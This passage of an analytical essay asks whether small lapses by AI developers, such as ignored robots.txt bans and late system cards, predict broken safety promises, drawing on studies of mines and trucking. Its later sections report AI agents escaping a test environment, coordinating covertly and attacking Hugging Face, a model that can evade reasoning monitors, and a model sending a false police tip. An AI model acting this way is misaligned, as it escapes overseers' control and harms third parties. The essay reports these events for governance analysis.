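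The table compares four kinds of event. The rate ratio is the event's rate per hour worked at mines that had a death the following year, divided by its rate at other mines. The last two columns give the change in the odds of a death for each additional event, first for that kind of event alone and then after Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other three kinds of event.

| Event | Rate ratio | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with controls |
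| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 1.7 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 2.1 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other injury needing medical treatment | 1.7 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event in which nobody was hurt | 6.7 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each of the four kinds of event predicts deaths on its own. But larger mines have more of these events and more deaths, and controlling for mine size removes most of the association. The associations in the two middle rows are then no longer statistically significant.

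Events that hurt nobody (bottom row) still predicted deaths after the controls, and they were nearly seven times as frequent at mines where somebody died the following year. This is less surprising given that American mines only have to report serious events of this kind, such as explosions, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, failures of hoisting equipment and unplanned roof falls. About 75% of the reported events without injuries were falls from the roof or the rock face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath.

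There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The difference between the odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.01 is so small that it could be chance, even though only one of them is statistically significant. More importantly, Yorio and Moore didn't control for the type of mine. Roof falls happen in underground mines, but 46% of the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which generally work in the open. Some of the sevenfold difference must therefore come from the danger of underground mining itself, rather than from differences in how well underground mines are run.

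The triangle also depended on how they measured severity. When they grouped mines by the total number of working days lost to injury, they got a much neater pattern. After allowing for hours worked, mines with 1 to 16 lost days were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines with none, while the odds of a death were 1.75 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 days and 2.69 times as high for mines with more than 100. They concluded that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths, but that nobody can say by how much. Even this goes a little beyond their evidence, because they didn't study what happens when a mine deliberately reduces its minor incidents, and BP had an explosion despite reducing its injuries.

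### The same causal path

The rule that best fits these cases is that a minor breach predicts a disaster when it can lead to the disaster or shares a cause with it. Sometimes the breach is an early step towards the disaster, like the high liquid levels in the tower at Texas City, or a truck driver's failure to yield that happens not to cause a crash. In other cases, both result from the same underlying problem. A company that skimps on maintenance will have both dead lights and bad brakes, so dead lights predict crashes even when the brakes are what cause them.

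This explains why severity alone is a poor guide. A rock that falls on an empty floor is less serious than a broken wrist, but it is more similar to a fatal accident. It also explains why the injury rate at Texas City did not predict the explosion. The people, budgets and equipment that prevent falls are mostly different from those that prevent explosions, so a company can be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other.

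The airline result is the hardest to reconcile with the rule, since serious non-fatal accidents and fatal ones presumably share many causes. But the airline numbers are too small to provide much evidence.

### The false log book

A better test is the truck driver's log book, in which drivers record their working hours. A false entry in a log book can't make a truck crash. It is a paperwork offence, much like the safety forms that workers at Texas City signed without doing the work. Yet drivers with a false or missing log were 49% more likely to crash. When Markus and Murray had a computer build their combined model one violation at a time, always adding the most statistically significant one, the log book went in first. (This doesn't mean it had the largest effect. Log book violations are common, so there was more evidence about them than about rare offences like failing to yield.)

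The obvious defence of the rule is that drivers falsify their logs to hide driving for too long, and tired drivers crash. If that were the full explanation, making the logs accurate should make drivers safer. From the end of 2017, the US required most trucks to carry electronic devices that record driving time automatically, which makes cheating harder. Markus and Murray describe University of Arkansas research that found carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the rules on hours after the change, but 26% more for unsafe driving.

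So at least some of these drivers seem to have been short of time. When they could no longer drive extra hours, they drove faster or less carefully. False logs predicted crashes partly because time pressure leads to both. Similarly, the companies that the authorities caught underpaying their staff switched to misreporting their accounts.

The rule holds only if "the same causal path" includes pressures like this one, but that broader reading makes the rule easier to abuse. Anyone can think of a common cause for almost any two kinds of misconduct, especially after seeing that they are correlated. To use the rule for prediction, someone has to name the shared cause in advance and then look for separate evidence of it. The electronic devices provided some of that evidence in the case of log books.

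### Which AI norms share a path with a promise to halt?

Nobody has data on AI developers like the inspection records for trucks or mines, so the best anyone can do for now is to say in advance which causes minor violations and disasters share.

| Small norm | Large commitment | What they may have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a complete system card on time | Halting a model that is over a threshold | The same tests, many of the same staff, and pressure from the same launch date |
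| Reporting benchmark scores fairly | Judging honestly whether a model is over a threshold | Freedom to choose how to run a test and which results to report |
| Obeying robots.txt | Halting a model that is over a threshold | Perhaps only the senior managers |

The system card looks like the most promising predictor of the three. If a developer publishes one late because it released the model before its safety staff had finished testing, the same haste could lead it to release a dangerous model. If the tests were finished and the company's web team caused the delay, the lateness probably has little to do with that risk. Outsiders need to find out why the card was late before they read much into the date.

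Benchmarks are less straightforward because a developer wants its model to look as capable as possible on them, but may want it to look less capable on a test for dangerous abilities. Still, a company that chooses settings to get the result it wants on one kind of test might well do the same on the other.

The most informative small events are probably ones that outsiders never see. American mines must report roof falls even when nobody is hurt. The equivalent for an AI developer would be running a danger test on the wrong version of a model, or releasing a model before the test results were in, in a case where the model turned out to be harmless. California's law mostly doesn't require AI developers to report near misses like these, so companies can keep them private.

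The connection between robots.txt and a promise to halt is the hardest to identify, because a crawler that ignores the file doesn't bring a dangerous model any closer to release. Different staff probably handle the crawler and the safety tests, so any common cause is likely to be the senior managers, who decide how much a competitive advantage is worth and which rules can be relaxed for it. To use a crawler's record as evidence about those managers, you would want some reason to think they knew what the crawler was doing.

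## What does obeying robots.txt measure?

Outsiders probably have more data on robots.txt than on any other small norm, because anyone who runs a website can check whether visitors obey it. The owner puts a text file at the top level of the site, which might read:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Under the first two lines, ExampleBot, an invented program, must stay out of the whole site. The asterisk stands for all other programs, which may go anywhere except the drafts folder. A program has to download the file, find the lines that apply, and follow them, because the file itself doesn't block anyone.

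The server's log shows breaches, along with the time and network address of each request. If ExampleBot requests robots.txt and then, two seconds later, a disallowed essay about bees, it broke a rule it had already received. If it requests the essay without ever requesting robots.txt, it also broke the rule, but perhaps only because nobody programmed it to check the file.

AI developers use both crawlers and fetchers. A **crawler** collects pages on its own schedule, to train models or build a search index. A **fetcher** loads a page because somebody asked a chatbot a question. OpenAI's GPTBot is a crawler that collects training data, and its ChatGPT-User is a fetcher. The difference became important in late 2025, when OpenAI stopped promising that its fetcher would obey robots.txt.

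### Four files on one website

In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt file on a busy Duke University website every two weeks and tracked how bots reacted (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). The first version, a baseline, asked bots to avoid only three addresses. The second asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third asked bots to avoid everything except one folder, and the fourth asked them to avoid the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines, at the university's request.

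For each bot, the researchers calculated a compliance ratio from 0 to 1. For the 30-second rule, this is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the partial ban, it is the share of requests that went to the open folder or to robots.txt, which bots may always read. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt count as compliant, so a bot that requests only that file scores 1, and one that requests it once and then requests 49 other pages scores 0.02.

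| Bot | Company | 30-second wait | Partial ban | Full ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Apple | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
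| Average, weighted by traffic | | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Average compliance fell as the rules got stricter. If AI developers treat rules in general this way, a good record on lenient rules is poor evidence that they will follow strict ones, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

But the average is misleading. Many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before robots.txt asked for it, so the first column starts high regardless of obedience. The average also includes a lot of traffic from obscure scripts and automated browsers, which almost completely ignored the full ban. Crawlers that collect AI training data scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.77 on the three rules, so they obeyed the strictest one best.

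GPTBot and ChatGPT-User both broke the partial ban most of the time, then obeyed the full ban every time. A company determined to take forbidden pages would have ignored both. More likely, OpenAI's software misread the partial ban's more complicated file or used an old copy of it. ClaudeBot and Amazonbot handled the same file, so the failure is some evidence about how careful OpenAI is, but very little about how honest it is.

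Applebot's 0.04 probably doesn't indicate a breach. According to Apple's support pages, Applebot follows the instructions for Google's crawler when a robots.txt file includes them but doesn't mention Applebot. Duke's file allowed Google's crawler almost everywhere, and Applebot's behaviour didn't change significantly under any of the new rules.

A bot scores higher on this ratio if it checks the file more often. Under the full ban, a bot that reads robots.txt ten times and takes ten forbidden pages scores 0.5, while one that reads it once and takes the same ten pages scores 0.09.

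A smaller study supports the innocent explanation for Applebot. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two websites, one with a robots.txt file that banned all bots with an asterisk and one with a file that banned AI bots by name. Over six months, nine AI bots visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the file, including Applebot, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot. Bytespider downloaded it and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, but obeyed it when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open the sites.

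Smaller companies did much worse. Apps in ChatGPT's store can load web pages through fetchers that other companies run. Liu and colleagues tested 23 of these, and 20 never requested robots.txt.

The Duke results also allow a small test of whether bots are more likely to obey robots.txt when their operators have publicly promised that they will. Kim and colleagues list 18 bots whose operators had made this promise, and 11 of them scored above 0.9 under the full ban. None of the 10 bots whose operators had made no promise, or whose position was unknown, scored that high. (Perplexity is a doubtful case, because Kim and colleagues list it as making no promise, but Liu and colleagues found one.) So the promises predicted conduct, although each was about the same rule that the researchers tested. Of the seven bots that scored 0.9 or lower despite a promise, two belong to Microsoft and build previews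 of links that people share, which is closer to fetching than to crawling.

### TollBit's rising numbers

Both experiments ended in March 2025. Most later figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells a paywall that charges AI companies for access. TollBit gets more business if publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* reported that 3.3% of AI bots' requests broke a robots.txt ban in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit's figure was 13.3% for the second quarter of 2025 and, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*, 30% for the last quarter of that year. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* said the same data showed bots "largely" ignoring robots.txt, but 30% is too small a share to support that word.

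These percentages are calculated from totals that include visits to pages no rule closed, so they don't measure how often bots disobey the bans they encounter. The 3.3%, for example, is 9.7 million requests out of 294 million. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt completely, and 10% of its visits are to sites that ban it. Its figure is 10%. If more sites add bans and that share rises to 30%, its figure triples even though its behavior hasn't changed.

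New bans probably don't explain most of the early rise, because TollBit found that most publishers had banned the best-known bots before 2025. Part of the later rise may come from a change in the mix of traffic, since fetching rose by about 33% and training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. That shift is too small to explain the whole rise from 13% to 30%, so some bots probably began ignoring robots.txt more often.

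TollBit also counts every request for a closed page as a breach, regardless of the operator's stated policy. Some of these requests come from bots that haven't yet picked up a new rule. Most developers say they need 24 to 72 hours to register a change, and some bots seem to take much longer. At Duke, fewer than 40% of AI assistants' fetchers and AI search crawlers reread robots.txt at least once a week.

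Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* gives a TollBit figure of about 15% for the first half of 2026. That figure covers only fetchers on European sites, so it doesn't show a fall from 30%. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's YouBot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name.

Bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often on the median European site as on the median North American one, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. But only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in TollBit's data were European. Two other companies that track bots, Cloudflare and DataDome, don't see the same regional gap in scraping, so the gap may reflect TollBit's mix of customers.

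### OpenAI changes its rule

Much of what TollBit counts as disobedience no longer breaks OpenAI's stated policy. In mid-2025, that policy still let sites use robots.txt to ban any of OpenAI's bots. The trade site PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed this promise for ChatGPT-User from its documentation on December 9, 2025. OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts each request. It still tells sites that they can use the file to ban GPTBot and OpenAI's search crawler.

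Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Meta had already said that one of its fetchers might bypass robots.txt. In March 2026 Google added a new bot, Google-Agent, to its list of fetchers that generally ignore the file. Anthropic said in February 2026 that all three of its bots, including its fetcher, obey robots.txt.

The argument for exempting fetchers is that they load a page when somebody asks for it, as a web browser does, and nobody expects a browser to read robots.txt first. Also, robots.txt was created in 1994 to keep crawlers from overloading servers, which a fetcher loading one page is unlikely to do. Liu and colleagues, who have no bots of their own, agree that the standard doesn't clearly cover requests that users trigger.

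On the other side, a person using a chatbot may read only the answer and miss the adverts and subscription offer they would have seen in a browser. The chatbot may also open far more pages than its user would have.

A single fetch can also serve several users. TollBit set up a test page with a code that changed every second and asked chatbots to read it. ChatGPT gave different users the same code for about 30 minutes, so it was reusing a stored copy of the page, much as a search engine does. Claude was still reusing its copy after 16 days. If that is typical, obeying robots.txt may be less of a burden for Anthropic, because it needs to fetch pages less often.

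Reasonable people could disagree about the merits of OpenAI's change, but its timing is more relevant to prediction. OpenAI dropped the promise after fetching had become much more important to its product, when keeping the promise would have meant giving up more than before. On one group of TollBit's sites, ChatGPT-User's traffic grew nearly seventyfold between the third and fourth quarters of 2024.

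OpenAI may also have been breaking the promise before dropping it. Digiday reports that 42% of ChatGPT-User's requests in the last quarter of 2025 went to sites that had banned it. The new policy applied to only the last 23 of that quarter's 92 days. If traffic was steady and the fetcher obeyed every ban until December 9, that share could have reached only 25%, even if every later request broke a ban. So unless traffic jumped in December, or TollBit counted other bots as ChatGPT-User, the fetcher was ignoring bans while OpenAI still said it would respect them.

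An observer who scores OpenAI against its current policy will find no breaches by ChatGPT-User since December 2025, while TollBit will find many. Neither count includes OpenAI's revision of that policy, which is probably the most informative event because a developer can revise its safety framework in the same way.

### The dispute over Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a network company that now serves more than 20% of web domains, accused Perplexity of disguising its bots. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in their robots.txt files, and asked Perplexity's search engine about the sites, and it described their contents. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests came instead from a client that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and used addresses outside Perplexity's published list. In the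 same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped requesting pages.

Perplexity replied that its assistant isn't crawling when it loads pages at a user's request. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to Perplexity millions of requests from BrowserBase, which rents out automated browsers.

The first part of this reply is a defence of ignoring robots.txt but not of using a disguise, since a fetcher entitled to load a page can do so under its own name. The second part is about who sent the requests, which a site owner can't determine from a log. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking bots, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, its test of the new domains is fairly strong evidence that Perplexity's service got around a ban, regardless of whose browser it used.

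TollBit's own evidence against Perplexity is weaker. Over half a year, TollBit recorded 937 visits by Perplexity's bot to one site, while 7,203 people reached that site through Perplexity's links. TollBit concluded that undeclared bots were probably collecting the pages. But a service that stores a page can show the link to thousands of users after a single visit, and TollBit later found, in its experiment with the changing code, that other chatbots do store pages.

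### What the log misses

Much of the other traffic is anonymous. TollBit estimated that undeclared scrapers visited the average site about 1.9 million times in the last quarter of 2024, almost as often as declared AI bots. New York University's Engelberg Center surveyed the online collections of libraries, museums and similar institutions, and found that some bots clearly identified themselves while others tried to hide where they came from.

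A developer can also get pages from a company that has already collected them. Many companies that sell scraping services don't obey robots.txt by default, according to TollBit (2026). A perfect record for GPTBot or ClaudeBot therefore shows only how OpenAI or Anthropic behaves when it crawls under its own name.

A developer can also be blamed for an impostor's requests, because any visitor can call itself GPTBot. Kim and colleagues looked for bot names with over 90% of their requests coming from one network and a few from somewhere unexpected. They found 18 possible cases of impersonation, most with only a handful of suspicious requests. Those requests are too few to explain the low scores at Duke, though the university's filters may already have removed other impostors.

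A bot also can only disobey robots.txt on sites that have set rules for it. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. Only 9% of the European sites in TollBit's 2026 data banned Anthropic's fetcher, so it had few chances to disobey there. Many site owners don't know they can write such rules. Of 203 professional artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

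Google benefits from this more than anyone. According to Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*, almost no website completely bans Google's main crawler, Googlebot, because sites need to appear in its search results. Owners who want to be in the results but not in the training data can ban "Google-Extended", a name Google created for this purpose that no crawler uses. Googlebot collects the page either way, so the owner has to trust Google not to train on it, and outsiders can't observe whether Google complies with this part of robots.txt.

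Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* argues that using one bot for both search and training gives established search engines an unfair advantage, and that this pushes newcomers to be evasive. If that is right, some of the difference between Google's record and Perplexity's comes from their market positions.

The data may also get worse. Cloudflare announced that from September 15, 2026, it would by default block training crawlers and fetchers from pages with adverts on domains new to its network. If a bot is blocked, researchers can't observe whether it would have obeyed robots.txt.

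### Obedience and the law

Developers also have legal reasons to obey robots.txt. European copyright law lets companies copy text for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable way. According to the software company Thunderbit, European publishers and their lawyers have settled on robots.txt for reserving it.

The robots.txt commitment in the EU's Code of Practice covers both signatories' own crawlers and those that other companies run on their behalf. This should discourage signatories from hiring another company to ignore the file. But the clause is about collecting training data, so it doesn't clearly apply to fetchers.

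The Code came out in July 2025, after both experiments, so it can't explain why GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt in them. But a test run today would partly measure how seriously a company takes European copyright law. That might help predict whether the company will meet safety duties that a regulator enforces, but it is much less relevant to whether the company will keep a voluntary promise.

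### Which trait, if any?

A declared crawler's record measures only whether a company follows a well-known rule under its own name when any website can catch it breaking that rule. The training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all obey when a site bans them completely, so their records hardly distinguish these companies from each other. Their records do distinguish them from ByteDance, but ByteDance had not promised to obey, so the record of its crawler, Bytespider, isn't evidence of broken promises.

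Obeying robots.txt may also require less sacrifice than it seems to. The earlier model with sincere and opportunistic developers set the cost of obeying at 12, on the assumption that a developer that obeyed would go without the text. A developer that can license the same text, or buy it from a supplier, gives up much less, so an opportunist might obey too.

Fetchers are a better test because obeying immediately makes the product less useful, since the chatbot can't open the page its user asked about. Companies do differ here, and the difference shows how each one treats a rule that gets in the way of its product. This is much closer to what outsiders want to know about a promise to halt. But the evidence is roughly one decision per company, about a rule that was never clearly meant for fetchers, and a company could exempt them and still be very careful with a dangerous model.

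## Are safety disclosures on time and complete?

Of the small norms, publishing safety documents on time seems closest to a promise to halt. It is also easy to measure, by counting the days between a document's due date and its publication and calculating the share of the promised contents it includes.

The hard part in practice is deciding when the document was due and what the developer had promised to include. The table lists prominent cases since 2025, with each delay counted from the earliest due date a critic could reasonably defend.

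| Document | Due | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's system card for Deep Research | Launch, February 2025 | Weeks |
| Safety frameworks from six Seoul signatories | Paris summit, February 2025 | Still missing in December 2025 |
| Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | First public access, March 25, 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Google's fuller report on the same model | The same date | About 3 months |
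| OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4.1 | Launch, April 2025 | OpenAI chose not to publish one |
| xAI's final safety framework | May 10, 2025 | About 3 months |
| xAI's model card for Grok 4 | Launch, July 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Launches, June to September 2026 | Still missing in mid-September 2026 |

### When the clock starts

Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from March 25, 2025, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a safety report, despite commitments the company made at a meeting with the Biden administration in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card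 would come with the production launch.

One governance expert called the six-page card that followed "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and it promised a more detailed report once the final version was fully available.

The card was late only if experimental releases count as deployment. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Google therefore decides when the reports it is obliged to publish are due. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments and asked it to define deployment clearly (Fortune, 2025). The parliamentarians have the stronger argument, because calling a model experimental doesn't protect the people already using it.

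If the tests were finished before release, it is less likely that Google rushed the model out before its safety staff were ready, which would be the most worrying reason for a late card. But a basic card would then have taken very little effort, and Google still didn't publish one for three weeks.

OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", since its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. This is a more reasonable argument than Google's, which was about timing, because a model weaker than one already tested and released probably adds little danger. However, it lets a developer decide model by model which releases its promise covers, and an outsider counting breaches has to judge whether to accept each decision. OpenAI had no such argument for Deep Research, a tool that browses the web to write reports. Fortune reported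 that its system card came out weeks after the product.

xAI had set its own date, so there was little to dispute. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and a deadline of May 10 for the final one. The deadline passed without a document, as the watchdog group the Midas Project noticed and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. xAI then launched Grok 4 in July without a model card, and published both the card and a finished framework in August.

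xAI did better when it had a legal deadline. On December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, it updated its framework to say that it complies with the law (xAI, 2025). Executives with traffic offences also responded to enforced rules. But this is only one document, and a company can claim to comply without doing so.

The share of expected reports published by launch day, within 30 days and within a year is also a safer measure than the average delay. A report that never appears has no delay to average, so a developer could improve its average by not publishing its most troublesome reports. GPT-4.1 counts as a miss at all three points for readers who think OpenAI owed a report on it.

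These dates don't measure the quality of the disclosures. The main complaint about Meta's model card for Llama 4 was that it was about as brief as Google's. A developer can easily become more punctual by publishing less, so a record of dates is not very useful without a record of contents.

### One promise with one deadline

The Seoul commitments allow the fairest comparison across companies, because all sixteen signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the same deadline, the French summit of February 2025.

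METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of them are among the sixteen original signatories in AGORA's copy of the commitments, and the other two are Magic and NVIDIA. Six original signatories had not published a policy: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

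Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. No Chinese company is on METR's list, but DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, wasn't an original signatory and so had no deadline to miss. A count of broken promises would therefore rank DeepSeek above Zhipu.

Compliance looks worse under a stricter standard. The Midas Project (2025) found just after the summit that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to deliver every component of the promise. Meta is on METR's list and xAI had a draft, so the assessments differ partly because METR records whether a document exists, while the Midas Project checked whether it did everything the company had agreed to.

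The ten companies that published include all the American developers of the leading models, so this norm doesn't help much in choosing between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It does separate the leading developers from companies that mostly don't train the most capable models.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

By 2026 the disputes had moved from whether documents existed to what they contained. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to meet SB 53 and the European Code, covers four risk categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It defines three tiers for most categories. A model in the middle tier for loss of control can match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.

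In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, its three major releases since the newer framework came out. The cards instead used the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. That omission matters because two months earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

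OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular laws.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI a fairly good defence. OpenAI says there that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards "or in other reporting". The framework doesn't explicitly commit OpenAI to publishing the tier it assigns. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework covers self-improvement, so the system cards don't completely ignore the subject.

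However, the same document says that OpenAI reviews the tiers in each category before it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can't tell whether it did this for Astra. If it did, it already had the ratings and could have published them in a few lines, so omitting them was a lapse in transparency. If it didn't, it skipped a step in the procedure it is supposed to use to decide when to hold a model back, which is much more serious.

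Astra's card is otherwise hard to fault for timing or candour. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the release, despite the bad results in it. The card reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, and that it is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The card includes much of the evidence about loss of control, but not OpenAI's judgement of which tier that evidence supports.

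The complaint doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's practice much. By September 29, the card's change log had four new entries, covering a corrected health benchmark, updated alignment tests and some related products, but not tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, again organizes its assessment by the Preparedness Framework's categories. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI that month over security incidents. The lawsuit's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

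The three releases don't seem to be independent breaches. OpenAI probably decided once to organise its cards around the older framework, then used the same format each time. That is closer to one breach than three, although OpenAI kept to the decision after a watchdog had complained in public. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had also objected in February to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI called its own framework's wording "ambiguous".

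The older framework is also out of date. It commits OpenAI to review the text at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, notes that the text hadn't changed in the 17 months since April 2025. OpenAI may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, which would keep the promise. It is harder to excuse the framework's lack of safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI meant to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. In August, OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the document.

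### Training-data summaries

Laws requiring summaries of training data should provide a cleaner test, because they set the deadline and the summaries don't depend on last-minute safety tests. California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to post a summary by January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Act requires a similar public summary, using an official template, but gives developers until August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025.

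No public tally seems to exist of who met these requirements on time. Anyone could compile one for California by comparing developers' websites with archived copies from the first week of January. Assessing the contents would be harder. A developer facing copyright lawsuits has a strong reason to be vague about its data, so an on-time summary that names no sources would be better evidence of legal caution than of the developer's attitude to dangerous models. xAI opposed the rule more openly, suing California over AB 2013 just before the deadline. Opposing a rule in court is different from agreeing to it and then not complying.

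### How long incidents took to come out

An incident report isn't tied to a launch date, so its delay includes both the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Slow detection suggests poor monitoring, and slow reporting suggests a lack of candour.

The best-documented case involves OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents running on its unreleased models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled the dates, mostly from OpenAI's later statements.

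| 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | Agents are exchanging messages on an improvised board | 70 |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the test but advise that stopping it is "not required" | 24 |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server | 17 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after a repair | 14 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face | 0 |

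The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the police. It seems to have told the public within a few days of realising.

SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents didn't apply to this one, but it is a useful benchmark. OpenAI's disclosure came well within 15 days of when it connected the attack to its models, but nine days late if counted from June 27, when its staff first had good reason to worry. As with Gemini, most of the disagreement is about which date to count from.

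The first disclosure was also incomplete. OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together through message boards, Fortune (2026) reported. California opened a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If these allegations are true, OpenAI quickly disclosed the incident that a victim had already made public but was much slower to disclose the rest.

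Other developers' cases came out soon afterwards. Anthropic disclosed its first on July 30, nine days after OpenAI, and had disclosed four by September 9. Its September assessment of those cases left out another that British government testers had reported. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, according to CNN. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The closeness of these dates suggests that developers checked their records after OpenAI's case became public. If so, they had probably either failed to detect the intrusions through monitoring when they happened or not thought them worth announcing.

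A smaller incident at Anthropic shows why delays in detecting an incident should be considered separately from delays in reporting it. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune in October. The fault was in Anthropic's monitoring if it found the tip in September and called the police the next day, but in its willingness to admit mistakes if it found the tip in July and waited.

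Slow detection may be a more useful warning about a promise to halt than a late document, because a developer can't stop work on a model over behaviour it hasn't noticed. OpenAI has acknowledged that during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, it wasn't running the monitors that read its models' reasoning. That lapse is more like the roof falls in American mines than a late document is, because the same gap in monitoring could let something much worse go unnoticed.

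California's public summaries of critical incidents will not show outsiders which developers reported incidents late. The state must publish these summaries yearly starting in 2027, but the security company ObjectSecurity notes that they will anonymise and combine developers' reports. They may still show whether incidents are becoming more common.

### More promises, more breaches

A developer that makes more promises has more chances to break them. OpenAI could omit its risk tiers only because its framework defined them. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in October 2024, it disclosed that it had once completed a set of evaluations three days late, which almost nobody outside the company could otherwise have known. An observer who only counts breaches would mark Anthropic down for disclosing the delay and give a clean record to a developer with no evaluation schedule.

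Corrections have the same problem. OpenAI recorded in its change log for Astra that it had to revise some health scores because a test was misconfigured. A developer that keeps no change log will appear never to have made such a mistake.

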